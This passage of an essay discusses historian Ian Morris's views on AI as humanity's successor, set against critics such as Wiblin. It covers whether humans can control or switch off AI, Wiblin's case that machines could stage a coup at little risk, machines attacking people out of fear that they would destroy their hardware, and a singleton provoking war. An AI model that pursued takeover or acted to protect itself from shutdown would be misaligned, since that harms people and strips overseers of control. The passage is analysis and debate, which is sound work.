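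Morris also suggested a milder version, in which machines run the world and take little notice of people, who carry on with their own lives. Those lives might not look very different from today's, which makes this version surprisingly close to the stagnation he had ruled out.

The index measures what a society can do, not who or what does it, so none of this follows from it. A society scoring 5,000 could be made up of people with extraordinary tools or of machines alone. The long-run trend gives some reason to expect great change, but the idea that AI will be humanity's successor rests on the comparisons with Neanderthals and horses, which depend on the assumption that AI is like a species. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in *Science*, starts from a different assumption. If it is right, large models have more in common with writing or printing than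 with a rival species.

Morris uses the same comparison to explain his doubts that humans can control AI. He says that nobody can simply switch it off any more, and that Neanderthals could not have conceived of the threat from *Homo sapiens*, let alone organized a response. An essay from the Hoover Institution disagrees, arguing that the fate of AI will depend on the uses humans design and that "we are still driving the story."

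The comparison with Neanderthals is imperfect because people can clearly imagine the threat from AI and argue about what to do. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes a recent call from Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, to "slow the pace" at which companies improve AI models. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the leading companies, common safety standards and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Ferguson considers this a nonrational decision. Acting on the threat is harder than recognizing it, especially for companies and countries that compete with each other.

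### Would machines use violence?

Morris accepts that competition between species tends to be brutal, and says that, judging by the past record alone, humanity as we know it would probably be extinct quite soon. Yet he guesses that machines will have little reason to attack people. Humans fight over food and land, and even more over reputation and sex, most of which would mean nothing to a machine. Energy is an exception, but he expects a superintelligence to find new sources or capture more of the sun's output, making the amount humans use trivial.

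Morris also draws on his theory of war. He estimates that about one person in ten died violently in the ice age, and about one in a hundred in the twentieth century, despite two world wars. He argues that conquest created larger states, whose rulers stopped their subjects from killing each other because they wanted people to work and pay taxes. Violence gradually became a bad way to get things. Morris thinks machines could extend this trend by becoming so powerful that fighting them would be as foolish as fighting a modern state.

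Wiblin hopes for a peaceful outcome but argued against expecting one. Rulers of modern economies need productive citizens, but rulers who live off oil need little more than an army to hold the oil fields. If machines did all the work, people would have nothing to offer in trade. He expects human managers to follow the same course as human chess players, who improved a computer's play for a few years and then only added mistakes. Machines with different aims and far greater strength could then gain a lot from a coup at little risk. He pointed out that the United States is fairly peaceful now, but that its settlers first took almost all the land from the people who lived there.

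Wiblin's case seems stronger, partly because Morris's own theory supports it. In that theory, rulers protected their subjects because they wanted their labour and taxes. If machines want neither, they lack that reason for restraint. Morris can still say that machines would have no motive to attack, but he admits they might have one if they feared people would destroy their hardware. Wiblin would try to give machines an aversion to violence or preferences similar to people's, but Morris doubts that human rules could bind a vastly more capable mind.

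The theory of war also has critics. In *No true war is bad?*, John Q (2019) rejects the usual claim that war stimulates technology, and finds the claim that war brought peace and prosperity by creating big states much stranger. His title plays on the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a general claim by refusing to count the exceptions.

Morris worries more about the period before machines are in charge. He thinks Britain discouraged wars between states from 1815 to 1914, and that the United States and nuclear weapons have done so since 1945. He expects machine intelligence to take over this role. In the meantime, rivals may decide that the United States can no longer stop them, as he thinks Germany decided about Britain after 1890. *The Singleton Paradox* also warns that a singleton (an AI that makes the central decisions for whole societies) might set off a catastrophic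 war between those who have one and those still trying to build one, although it might instead free the world from war.

Morris said several times in the interview that he might be too optimistic. He also said that the more he learned about AI, the less equipped he felt to write about it in detail, and that a historian should work with someone who knows the field and can say when an idea is wrong. His lack of expertise matters more for his guesses about what machines will want than for his argument about limits, which rests mostly on history. He doesn't appear to have said or published anything substantial about AI since the interview, so his views date from the time of GPT-4.
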